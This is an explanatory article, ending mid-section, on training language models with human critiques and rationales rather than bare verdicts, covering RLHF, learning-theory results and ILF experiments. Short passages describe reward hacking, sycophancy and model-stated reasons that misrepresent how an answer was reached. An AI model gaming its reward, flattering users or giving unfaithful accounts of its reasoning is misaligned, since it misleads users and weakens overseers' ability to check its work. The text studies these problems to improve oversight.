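# Feedback that gives reasons: training AI models on explanations and asking them to explain themselves

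## What feedback on a model's output can say, and how it trains the model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, picks one, and repeats until it has a complete output. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text. They then train it on feedback about its own outputs, so that it answers questions and follows instructions in ways people find useful. Most of that feedback has been verdicts (good-or-bad judgements, scores or choices between outputs) given without reasons.

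People who judge a model's output usually have reasons they could write down. A model can also give reasons, by writing out how it reached an answer. Researchers study people's reasons as richer training material than verdicts alone, and models' reasons mostly as a way to check the models' work.

### One flawed summary

Suppose the leaflet for a painkiller tells adults to take one 200 mg tablet up to three times a day, and no more than 600 mg in 24 hours. A model summarises it: "Adults take two tablets three times a day. Do not take this medicine if you have had a stomach ulcer." The warning is right and the dose is double what it should be. Call this summary A. The model has also written a summary B, which gives the correct dose and happens to be a good deal longer. A pharmacist reviewing A could respond in any of these ways:

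| Kind of feedback | What the pharmacist gives |
|---|---|
| Verdict on one output | "Bad", or 2 out of 10 |
| Preference label | B is better than A |
| Scores on several qualities | Fluency 9, relevance 8, accuracy 1 |
| Marked passage | "two tablets": major error of accuracy |
| Edit | Replace "two tablets" with "one tablet" |
| Critique | "The dose is too high. The limit is 600 mg a day, which is three tablets, and this has patients taking six." |
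| Rationale | B is better than A "because B gives the right dose" |
| Label on a reasoning step | "Step 2 is wrong" |

The last row applies only if the model showed its working. Suppose it wrote: (1) each tablet contains 200 mg; (2) the daily limit is 1,200 mg; (3) so an adult can take six tablets a day, two at a time. Step 2 misreads the leaflet, but step 3 follows correctly from it. Labelling each step separates the misreading from the correct arithmetic in step 3.

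Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues cover most of these kinds in *Bridging the Gap*, their 2023 survey of feedback on machine-written text. They note that a single score is simple to use, but people find it hard to reduce a complicated judgement to one number, and their scores vary. Rankings tend to be easier to collect, but neither scores nor rankings capture in detail what is wrong with an output. Professional translators already give more detailed feedback under a standard scheme for judging translations, in which they mark each faulty span and record the type and severity of the error. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, and "descriptive preferences", in which a person compares features of behaviour rather than whole outputs. Neither list is presented as complete.

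A critique can apply to more cases than an edit that fixes the same fault. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives the example of a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. The teacher can mark the sum wrong, supply 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry. The remark about carrying applies to every sum with a carry in it, whereas the right answer corrects only this one. Similarly, the edit "one tablet" corrects one summary, while the critique "check the number of tablets against the daily limit" would also help with the next leaflet.

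Explaining a right answer is also different from criticising a wrong one. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) observe that most earlier work with explanations relied on already having a correct output and explaining why it was correct. Their feedback describes how to improve an output that may be poor, and giving it doesn't require a correct answer.

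### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train on preference labels. The model in training goes by the name of the policy, because it amounts to a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. RLHF has three steps:

1. The policy writes two or more outputs for each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.
2. Developers use these labels to fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns one number.
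3. The policy writes fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards outputs with high scores. A penalty for moving far from the starting model limits the shift.

Step 2 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) states it in the form that RLHF uses. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two summaries, then

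P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If the reward model gives B a score of 2 and A a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula yields 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. This is the predicted probability that a person will choose B over A. Scores of 102 and 101 would yield the same probability because the formula uses only the difference between them.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If the pharmacist picks B, the penalty is 0.31, and training pushes the two scores further apart with a strength proportional to 0.27, the probability the model gave to A. If the pharmacist picks A, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the scores closer together with a strength proportional to 0.73, the probability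 the model gave to B. Less probable labels therefore move the scores more. The calculation doesn't use the pharmacist's reason for choosing.

The formula also assumes that people's preferences line up in one order, because it gives each output a single score. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a point *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* makes about cyclic preferences in general. The scores also don't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. A 73 per cent share for B could mean that every rater found the choice close, or that 73 per cent were certain of B and the rest equally certain of A because they cared only about brevity. The fitted score difference is 1 in both cases, but the raters' reasons would at least tell them apart. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons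 do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on which raters and pairs the developers sampled and on how the method combines them.

Step 3 loses more detail. In the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm described by Fernandes and colleagues, the score multiplies the update for the whole output. A low score for summary A therefore lowers the probability of the correct ulcer warning as well as the wrong dose. The algorithm learns to treat the two differently only by trial and error over many samples, some of which will pair a correct warning with a correct dose.

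*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also covers direct preference optimisation, a common alternative that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This method uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and labels, so it has no more information to learn from.

A critique is text, so it can't be used directly in a formula that expects a number. Developers can instead show the model its first output and the critique, and have it write a refinement, a new version that takes the critique into account. They then train the model to produce the refinement from the original prompt alone. When the model trains on its own refinements, this is a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns to do without the critique what it could already do with it. Developers can also train the model to predict the critique itself. Song, Chen and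 colleagues (2026) develop both approaches in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They explain that some such step is necessary because a person's critique is available during training but usually not afterwards, when users want a good output at the first attempt, so a model that has only become good at following critiques doesn't help them.

### How much one label can carry

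A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Song and colleagues describe the ordinary training signal as "a single bit of information per rollout", where a rollout is one complete output.

A label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit of information on average, and most labels carry less. If the probability of one answer being picked is p, the expected information is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For the two summaries with scores of 2 and 1, p is 0.73 and the label carries about 0.84 bits. If one summary is so bad that 99 raters in 100 would reject it, the label carries about 0.08 bits. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, uses a different measure of information, proportional to p(1 − p), and also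 finds that the reward model learns most from close comparisons and little from easy ones.

Other formats can carry more information. A full ranking of four outputs has 24 possible values, so it can carry up to 4.6 bits. A five-point rating can carry up to 2.3 bits, though Lambert notes that developers who collect graded ratings often reduce them to a binary signal before training. Marking one faulty sentence in a text of sixteen carries up to 4 bits. A written critique has no fixed limit, because people can write as much as they like.

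The ceiling limits how much one piece of feedback can teach, but an actual critique may teach far less. Some of its words will be padding, some may be mistaken, and the model may be unable to use the rest. Critiques also take longer to write than labels. If a pharmacist could give twenty preference labels in the time it takes to write one critique, the critique has to teach more than the twenty labels would to be the better use of that time. Song and colleagues describe text feedback as richer than a score but cheaper to collect than a full demonstration.

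A model can still learn a great deal from many verdicts, even though each carries at most one bit. Developers collect them by the thousand, and RLHF has produced assistants that people like to use. But what the model learns depends on which outputs happened to be compared.

### Good scores on bad grounds

Summary B gives the right dose, and it is also longer than summary A. Suppose one reward model adds a point for a correct dose and another adds a point for greater length. Both score B at 2 and A at 1, and both give the pharmacist's choice of B a probability of 0.73, so more pairs like this one can't show which model is right. The two models disagree when a short summary has the right dose and a long one has the wrong dose. The first then gives the correct summary a probability of 0.73, while the second gives that probability to the dangerous one.

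Length here is a spurious feature, a property that accompanies good outputs in the training data but doesn't make them good. Lambert lists length and formatting among the known biases of reward models. A rationale could settle the question at once if the pharmacist writes "B gives the right dose" and the training method uses it. Labels alone could also settle it if somebody collected pairs in which the longer summary is worse. Collecting such pairs is easy for length, which anyone can measure, but much harder for a feature that nobody has noticed.

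A flawed reward model does damage once a policy trains against it. The policy can learn to produce outputs that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking. This does not require any intention to cheat, because the algorithm raises the probability of whatever scores well, whether the score reflects merit or a flaw in the scoring. Lambert's examples include the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became notorious in April 2025 for sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Agreement pleases many of the people who rate answers, so it is an easy way to get a high rating.

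A model can also give a right answer for the wrong reasons. Suppose it never reads the dosage section of a leaflet and writes "one tablet up to three times a day" because many painkiller leaflets contain that phrase. If the summary happens to be correct, it gets full marks under outcome supervision, which is feedback on the final answer only. The training then strengthens the habit of guessing, and the guess will be wrong if the next leaflet is for a drug that patients take once a day. Lambert similarly notes that reward models trained on outcomes don't detect errors in the reasoning when the answer is right. Process supervision, which is feedback on the steps that lead to the answer, is meant to catch these errors, but it can work only on steps that someone is able to see.

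### Reasons from people and reasons from models

To see the steps, people rely on text that the model writes, so here the model gives reasons to people. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from people giving feedback to a model. Feedback must let people express what they know and give the model something it can learn from. An explanation of the model's behaviour must describe accurately what the model does, which is called fidelity, and people must be able to understand it. These two requirements conflict, because an explanation simple enough to follow must leave things out.

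Explanations given to a model can fail in different ways from explanations the model gives. A pharmacist's critique may misstate the leaflet, or it may be correct and still have no effect on the model. A developer can detect the first fault by checking the critique against the leaflet and the second by testing the model after training. A model's stated reasons, meaning whatever it says about why it answered as it did, can be false even when the answer is correct. "I took the dose from the section for adults" is a claim about a computation inside the model, so a developer can't check it against the leaflet. Developers need special tests to measure faithfulness, which is the degree to which stated reasons match what actually produced the answer.

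A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model produces each word based on all the words before it, so a chain of thought can change the answer. For example, a model that writes "the daily limit is 1,200 mg" is likely to go on to give a dose within that limit. An explanation that the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. At best it accurately reports how the model reached the answer, but it may only be a plausible story of the kind that people tell about such answers. A chain of thought may not affect the answer either. The model may already be likely to answer "two tablets" before it starts reasoning, in which case it would have given that answer anyway.

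If the reasons are sound, both directions could help people oversee AI systems. The pharmacist's critique shows the model where the error is and directs training at the dose rather than the length, so good behaviour is more likely to carry over to new leaflets. The pharmacist could likewise use the model's working to find the misread limit in step 2 without rereading the whole leaflet. The working could also reveal that a correct dose came from a guess, and a pharmacist who knew about the guessing could predict which leaflets the model will get wrong before any patient reads the summary. Finding a wrong step is useful even if that step didn't affect the answer. The other two uses depend heavily on faithfulness, because a false account of how the model reached its answer leads to false predictions.

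Different kinds of evidence can establish different things about these hopes. A theorem can show how much faster a learner could learn from reasons than from verdicts, but only for learners and teachers that meet its assumptions, which real models and raters may not. Training experiments compare a model that received reasons with one that did not, and can show that the reasons helped on particular tasks. They give the strongest evidence when both models had the same number of examples or the same amount of human time, because extra data could otherwise explain the gain. Studies of people can test whether raters' reasons are good, and whether people catch more errors when they read a model's reasoning than when they read only its answer. To test whether a stated reason drove an answer, researchers change the supposed cause and check whether the answer changes. If a model's stated reason is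 that it took a dose from the leaflet, but changing the dose in the leaflet leaves the summary unchanged, the stated reason is false. Passing this test supports the stated reason only for that prompt and that kind of cause. Observations of deployed systems involve real users and real stakes, but they seldom include a comparison group, so they are better at showing that a failure happens than at showing why.

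## Theory: how much faster a learner can go when it is told why

Suppose a learner has to find a lock's six-digit code by trying codes. If the learner sees only whether the lock opens, each failure rules out one of the 1,000,000 possible codes, so the search could take 1,000,000 guesses, and takes about half that on average. If someone also tells the learner which positions are wrong after each guess, the learner can start with 000000, keep the digits that are right and change the rest to 1, then change any that are still wrong to 2, and so on. Each position has only ten possible digits, so the learner needs at most 10 guesses.

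The learner at the lock needs so many guesses because it can only ask "Is it this code?", and the answer is almost always no. The first answer carries about 0.00002 bits on average. Picking out one code in a million takes about 20 bits, so even with a limit of one bit per verdict, 20 well-chosen yes-no questions, such as "Is the first digit below 5?", would be enough.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a similar problem, in which the learner must find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps and each step has S possible texts. They work out how the difficulty grows under four kinds of feedback. The code is a chain of this kind with L = 6 and S = 10, so it is possible to count the guesses directly:

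| Feedback after a wrong guess | Most guesses needed for the code | How difficulty grows with L and S |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 1,000,000 | S^L |
| The first wrong position | 55 | S × L |
| The first wrong position and the digit that belongs there | 7 | L |
| The whole code | 2 | Constant |

Naming the first wrong position lets the learner find the six digits one at a time instead of searching over all their combinations. A seventh digit would raise the first count to 10,000,000 but the second only to 64. In this sense, learning from feedback in language can be exponentially faster than learning from a reward.

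### Hypotheses, hidden rewards and the transfer eluder dimension

In the general version of the problem, the learner repeatedly takes an action, such as entering a code or recommending a film, and receives text feedback. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1 that measures how good it was, but the learner never sees the reward. A hypothesis links the text to the reward by describing the problem fully enough to determine both. For example, "this user likes recent fantasy films" implies which recommendations are good and what the user would say about the others. One hypothesis is true, but the learner doesn't know which.

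The learner also needs a way to turn text into evidence. Xu and colleagues give it a verifier, a function that takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they aren't. In their example, a coin's probability of landing heads could be 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner calls heads and hears "match", that rules out only 0. After a wrong call, a bare "miss" would not rule out a fair coin, but "miss, and the coin seems to favour tails" would count against it.

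Their measure of difficulty is the transfer eluder dimension. A new action is independent of the actions already tried if two hypotheses can both fit all the feedback so far and still predict rewards for the new action that differ by more than some tolerance. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of the ones before it. Roughly, it counts how often the learner can still be unsure of a reward after understanding all the feedback it has received. If the feedback is only whether a guessed code is right, the learner can be unsure almost a million times, because two hypotheses that name different untried codes both fit all the failures so far. If the feedback is the whole code, the learner knows the answer after one guess. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite.

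Xu and colleagues then give an algorithm, HELiX, with a guarantee in terms of this dimension. After each piece of feedback, HELiX discards the hypotheses that fit the record clearly worse than the best one does. If a single action is best under all the survivors, it takes that action. Otherwise it acts on whichever surviving hypothesis promises the highest reward. Its regret, the total reward it loses over T rounds compared with always taking the best action, is at most

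Regret(T) = Õ( T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d )

d is the transfer eluder dimension, N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can distinguish, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Halving that average can take 16 times as many rounds. For verifiers whose penalty is a squared error, the exponent of T falls to 1/2, and halving the average loss takes four times as many rounds.

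A companion result is that, by this measure, learning from text is never harder than learning from rewards, provided the feedback lets the verifier separate any two hypotheses to the extent that their rewards differ. Feedback such as "Nice try" doesn't meet this condition. Xu and colleagues point out that the dimension can overstate the difficulty. If the feedback always names a best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, d can be infinite even though the learner succeeds on its second attempt.

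The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true hypothesis must be among the candidates, and the learner must be able to work out which actions any hypothesis favours. The verifier must interpret the feedback correctly. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one. The learner can tolerate scattered errors because they average out, but not a consistent error. Suppose the code starts with 4 and the adviser always calls a 4 in that position wrong. A learner that trusts the adviser rules out the 4 and never opens the lock, however good the rest of the advice is. The same thing happens if the adviser is right but the learner counts positions from the wrong end.

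Xu and colleagues also tried a version of HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposing the hypotheses. This version earned more reward than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when the model wrote one line of reasoning and acted on it. Both received the same text feedback, so the experiment tested a way of exploring, not whether learning from text feedback is faster than learning from rewards.

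### Teachers who name a feature

An older line of theory deals with a narrower kind of reason. In 1990 Croft and Das studied a system in which a person who labelled a document "sports" could also highlight a telling word such as "goalie". Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a more exact protocol in 2018, called discriminative feature feedback. For example, the learner sees a new animal, labels it a zebra, and points to an earlier zebra as its reason. If the animal is a horse, the teacher corrects the label and names a feature that separates it from the earlier zebra, such as its lack of stripes. The learner can then add "has stripes" to its rule for zebras.

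Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, consider a teacher who sorts all cases into m groups, each with one label, where some feature separates any two groups whose labels differ. With such a teacher, the 2018 algorithm makes at most m² mistakes, no matter how many features exist, because each of the m rules needs at most one correction for every other group. They prove that no algorithm can do better than the order of m². The protocol also makes it practical to learn some rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" that are computationally hard to learn from labels alone.

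The gap between learning with and without reasons can be much wider. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) constructs a problem with an infinite list of yes-no features, in which the correct label is the value of one of them. A learner given only labels can be wrong on every case in an endless sequence. With feature feedback, it makes only one mistake, because the teacher then names the feature that determines the label.

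That contrast depends on the list being infinite. With a million features, a learner given only labels could follow the majority of the remaining features. Every mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so the learner would make at most 19. Labels are far more useful here than at the lock because one label can rule out half a million candidates, while a failed code rules out only itself.

Teachers' errors change the comparison between explanations and labels alone. Suppose a learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, but the actual teacher errs in up to k rounds. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that a learner can keep its mistakes to (k + 1)d + k, and that for some problems no learner can guarantee fewer than (k + 1)d − k − 2. With d = 10 and k = 5, these bounds are 65 and 53. With labels alone, the corresponding figure is k plus a term of the order of √(kd) + d. When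 there are many wrong labels, each therefore adds roughly one mistake, while a bad round with explanations can add about d. In the worst-case problem, the explanations are useless until the learner has collected d of them about the same example, and all d are wasted if that example had a false label.

Some problems tolerate exceptions better. Dasgupta and Sabato had already protected the m-group learner against exceptions, which are awkward cases such as a penguin or a platypus. Their algorithm changes a rule only after more cases have pointed to the same feature than the exceptions alone could account for. For ten groups, it makes at most 110 mistakes with a perfect teacher and at most 915 with five exceptions that might all mislead in the same way. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) later reduced the limit's growth with the number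 of exceptions from quadratic to linear.

### The cost of misreading a critique

A person who rejects a film with "I wanted something from the 90s" has stated a requirement that applies to every other film too. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, build a theory on this observation. They assume that the user has K fixed requirements, all of them on a known list of candidates. A learner that misreads a critique and adopts a false requirement may rule out every good answer. Their algorithm, TRACE, therefore tests a requirement named in a critique by producing several outputs that satisfy it, and adopts it only if none of the replies contradicts it.

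A learner that uses critiques only to detect contradictions has to test candidates without guidance, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the length of the list. If the learner also follows up the missing requirements it finds in critiques, it needs on the order of K/p tests, however long the list is, where p is the chance that an informative critique yields a requirement the learner was missing. The proof allows the learner to overlook requirements in a critique, but it assumes that the learner never extracts a false one. It also assumes that every wrong candidate on the list would exclude all the best outputs.

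The simulations only partly match the formula. In a version of the game Mastermind with three positions, Li and colleagues raised the number of colours from 3 to 20, which increased the number of candidates from 9 to 60. The average number of tests in blind search rose from 9 to 51, and the success rate fell from 100 to 74 per cent. With named requirements, the average rose from 4 tests to 18, and the success rate stayed at 99 per cent or more. Naming the requirement saved more than half of the tests, but the number still rose more than fourfold. The formula could account for that increase only if critiques yielded missing requirements less often when there were more colours.

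To measure the harm from misreading feedback, the researchers replaced half of the requirements decoded from a simulated film-watcher's feedback with false ones. TRACE's success rate fell from 90 to 60 per cent, while that of the best method that adopted every requirement at once fell from 23 to 8 per cent. Testing a critique before acting on it limits the damage, provided the learner can recognise a contradiction. These runs used fixed rules to detect contradictions. When a language model did this instead, in the version of TRACE that searches blindly, the share of runs that ever reached an acceptable list of films fell from 57 to 21 per cent.

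### When verdicts are nearly as good

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that feedback on every step often has only a limited statistical advantage over a single score for the whole attempt. They compare records of past attempts, each H steps long, that include a score for every step (process supervision) with records that include only the total (outcome supervision). Learning from outcome supervision is statistically no harder, up to factors that are polynomial in H. Such factors, like H² or H³, grow far more slowly than 2^H.

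Their method looks for step scores that add up to the recorded totals, and then uses these as if a person had supplied them. The obvious danger is that errors cancel, with one step scored too high and another too low by the same amount. But if many attempts pass through the same situation and arrive or leave by different routes, the errors can't cancel in all of them. The error in estimating a new policy's average reward is at most of the order of

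H^(3/2) × √( C × log(M/δ) / n )

where n is the number of recorded attempts, M is the number of candidate scoring rules and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often the new policy takes that action in that situation and how often the recorded attempts did. If the new policy does something ten times as often as the records show, C is at least 10.

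In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated the difference more exactly. Outcome supervision multiplies the error by an extra factor of H, the number of steps in the task, and no method can avoid this in the worst case. Equal accuracy then takes H² times as many attempts, or 100 times as many for a ten-step task, even though outcome supervision is "no harder up to polynomial factors." Step-by-step scoring needs ten labels per attempt, however, so outcome supervision needs only ten times as many labels.

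Both papers extend their guarantees to preference labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Jia and colleagues' bound for this case includes a factor of e^(2V), where V is the range of possible total scores, because a comparison provides little information when one option scores much higher than the other. For V = 5, the factor is about 22,000.

Developers can also turn verdicts into step labels by using more computing time. They have the model finish the task many times from just before a step and from just after it, and measure how much the step changes the success rate. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding this change leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Rewarding the success rate after the step, without subtracting the rate before it, can lead to a worse policy.

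### Why the code doesn't contradict this

The code has only six steps, so a polynomial factor in H can't account for a million guesses. The learner may need that many because the lock opens only if every digit is right, so five correct digits look the same as none. Jia and colleagues instead assume a verdict that adds up the scores of the steps. If the lock displayed the number of correct digits, it would still give no reasons, but the learner could change one digit at a time, watch the count, and finish within 55 guesses. Ren and Xie prove that for all-or-nothing goals like opening this lock, a learner working from past attempts may need on the order of 2^H of them, or over a billion for 30 steps, even if the attempts cover every single step well.

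We can write the lock's verdict as a sum in which each of the first five digits scores 0 and the last scores 1 if the whole code is right. The theorem then applies, but the "situation" at the last step has to include the five digits before it. A random guess is right one time in a million, so C is 1,000,000 and the guarantee is useless. Jia and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for language models that build an answer word by word. The situation there is all the text so far, so C becomes a ratio between whole outputs and can grow exponentially with their length.

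*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) places long reasoning chains outside the favourable case for this reason. In its model, evidence about an early step fades by a constant factor with each later step, so the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the chain's length. Labelling each step solves this problem, but training on the sum of the labels rewards chains that are nearly correct and still wrong. For example, a chain of 100 steps that are each 99 per cent reliable gets 99 steps right on average, but all 100 are right only 37 per cent of the time.

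Even on short tasks, learning from the total score can take far more attempts than learning from a score for each step. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove a polynomial guarantee for learners that gather their own data, under a related coverage condition. They also construct a two-step task in which learning from the total takes a number of attempts exponential in d, the number of parameters in the reward rule. With a score for each step, the number grows only as d².

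### From proofs to annotators and language models

The learner at the lock starts with no idea of the code, but a language model starts training with a great deal of knowledge. If a model already gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time, it gets the whole code right 53 per cent of the time, and a bare verdict carries almost a full bit of information. If a task has a thousand steps and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, only about one attempt in 23,000 succeeds, so a bare verdict again carries very little information on average. Song and colleagues analyse such rare rewards in training with text feedback. The value of reasons depends heavily on the success rate, and developers cannot use a theorem to predict how often a particular model will succeed at a particular task before training.

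The proofs also assume teachers whose feedback is more reliable than that of any known group of annotators. A pharmacist might reject a summary because of its dose and then write "too wordy", which is true but isn't why she rejected it. If annotators make different errors, the errors may average out. If they all give the same easy reason, the assumption of unbiased feedback fails, and the proofs don't show how common that is. The proofs also count guesses, mistakes and attempts, but not the time it takes to write a critique.

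HELiX and the feature-feedback algorithms keep explicit hypotheses or rules and revise them to fit the evidence. Training a language model on a critique shifts the probabilities of words, which is not guaranteed to remove a wrong rule. Li and colleagues found that a model can fail to make full use of feedback even when no training is involved. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B either the full text of the feedback or a yes-or-no summary of it, using three prompting methods on three tasks. The full text contained everything in the summary, but the model did better with the summary in seven of the nine comparisons. When they decoded the text and gave the model the requirement it named, the model beat its full-text score in all nine.

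## Training experiments with critiques written by people

Training on critiques works only if some model can act on them. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether language models could do this, using sentences that contained up to ten offensive words. The critique named up to three words to remove, and the model had to return the sentence without those words but otherwise unchanged. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time. A version with about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time, and smaller ones about 1 per cent. The researchers therefore used only the largest models to test their training algorithm, which they later named imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

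### One summary through the algorithm

ILF trains the policy on refinements, with an extra step that chooses among several of them. For the painkiller leaflet, one round would go like this:

1. The policy writes summary A, with its doubled dose.
2. The pharmacist writes her critique of the dose.
3. A model that can follow instructions receives the leaflet, summary A and the critique, and writes several refinements. One gives the right dose and keeps the ulcer warning. Another still says "two tablets". A third corrects the dose but drops the warning.
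4. A scoring method picks the refinement that best follows the critique. In the 2023 version, a model answers whether the new text incorporates the feedback, and the score is the probability it gives to "Yes".
5. Developers fine-tune the policy, which means training it further, to produce the chosen refinement from the leaflet alone.

Step 4 could select the refinement without the warning, because the critique mentions only the dose. If it selects the fully correct refinement, step 5 makes both the right dose and the warning more probable. A low score in RLHF would not make the warning more probable. But the policy never trains on the critique, so it can learn to check tablets against the daily limit only by imitating many summaries that get this right.

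### The algorithm as Bayesian inference

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, show that ILF can be read as Bayesian inference, which reweights prior probabilities by how well each possibility fits the evidence. The prior is the policy's probability of writing each output, and the evidence is that a person finds the output good. Suppose the policy writes "one tablet" with probability 0.2 and "two tablets" with probability 0.8, and a pharmacist would approve the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. Multiplying each probability by its approval rate gives 0.18 and 0.08, so the updated probability of "one tablet" is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

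In general, let c be the leaflet, x a summary, π the policy and G the event that a person finds the summary good. Training should raise the probability of G. For any distribution q over summaries,

log P(G | c) = log Σₓ π(x | c) P(G | c, x) ≥ Σₓ q(x) log [ π(x | c) P(G | c, x) / q(x) ]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when q(x) is proportional to π(x | c) P(G | c, x), which is the update in the tablet example. Nobody can compute this q over all possible texts, so ILF approximates it by collecting a critique, sampling refinements and keeping the best. Once q is fixed, only the sum Σₓ q(x) log π(x | c) on the right-hand side depends on the policy. Raising this sum is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen refinements. Each further round improves q and then π.

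Korbak and colleagues showed in 2022 that RLHF, with its penalty for moving far from the starting model, has a similar interpretation. The derivation for ILF assumes that critiques are informative and that refinements improve on the first output, so it isn't evidence for either. It also uses a model's "Yes" in place of a person's approval.

### From 100 critiques to 5,000

For the 2022 study, Scheurer and colleagues had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarise 100 Reddit posts. They wrote the critiques of these summaries themselves, and InstructGPT then wrote 20 refinements of each summary. The researchers used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to pick the refinement closest to each critique, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen refinements. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51 per cent of the time,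 compared with 35 per cent for InstructGPT and 44 per cent for GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first summaries.

ILF won 57 per cent of comparisons with that last model. The test used 100 new posts and had a standard error of 5 points, so it was too small to establish that the critiques had helped. The study also did not compare ILF with preference learning or with fine-tuning on summaries written by people.

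The 2023 study added both comparisons and used up to 5,000 posts. For each post, a hired annotator chose the better of two summaries, wrote a critique of a third and wrote an ideal summary. The critique had to address the summary's most important shortcoming, which was missing content in 77 per cent of cases and inaccuracy in only 16 per cent. The researchers then measured how often evaluators preferred each model's summary to a human one:

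| Model, trained on 5,000 examples where applicable | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the annotators' ideal summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned with ILF | 31.3% |
| ILF, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

These win rates are lower than those of 2022 partly because the human summaries were better. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' 72 per cent of the time. ILF's win rate is only 2.4 points higher than that of fine-tuning on the ideal summaries, and each rate has a standard error of 1.7 points. However, ILF was also ahead with smaller training sets.

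Preference labels did better than critiques when each was used alone. A reward model trained on the annotators' choices picked the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following GPT-3, and the chosen summaries beat those from every fine-tuned model, including the one trained with ILF. Annotators also took about a third as long to give a label as to write a critique. However, GPT-3 has to write 64 summaries for every request. Scheurer and colleagues used this selection method instead of reinforcement learning because it often performs about as well.

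In a separate evaluation, combining ILF with the reward model gave the best result, 50.8 per cent. This suggests that models learn partly different things from critiques and labels. But the main comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the ideal summaries and combined with the same reward model, so it can't show that the combination needs critiques.

With only 100 critiques, ILF did worse than the instruction-following model did without further training, which reversed the 2022 result. The researchers suspect that their own critiques had been easier to use because they often stated what the summary should contain. Choosing the refinement most similar to the critique also stopped working, and beat a random choice in only 48 per cent of comparisons. Asking a model whether the refinement followed the critique beat a random choice in 56 per cent, and choosing the longest refinement did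 so in 65 per cent. Most critiques asked for missing content, so longer refinements may have been better, but evaluators may also have favoured length for its own sake.

Much of the improvement in the refinements occurred even without a critique. When the model was told only to improve its summary, evaluators preferred the new version 59 per cent of the time. A critique raised this to 64 per cent, and choosing the best of five refinements raised it to 69 per cent. The critique had a clearer effect on how often the new version fixed the annotator's main complaint, which rose from 31 to 50 per cent. The main comparison didn't include a model fine-tuned on refinements written without critiques, so it is unknown how much the critiques contributed to the trained policy.

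### Critiques of code

Developers can choose refinements more reliably when the task is writing code, because they can run a program and check its results. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, using a set of 974 beginners' programming tasks. One task was to add the three smallest positive numbers in a list. The model's program included negative numbers, and the annotator explained that it should ignore negatives and zero.

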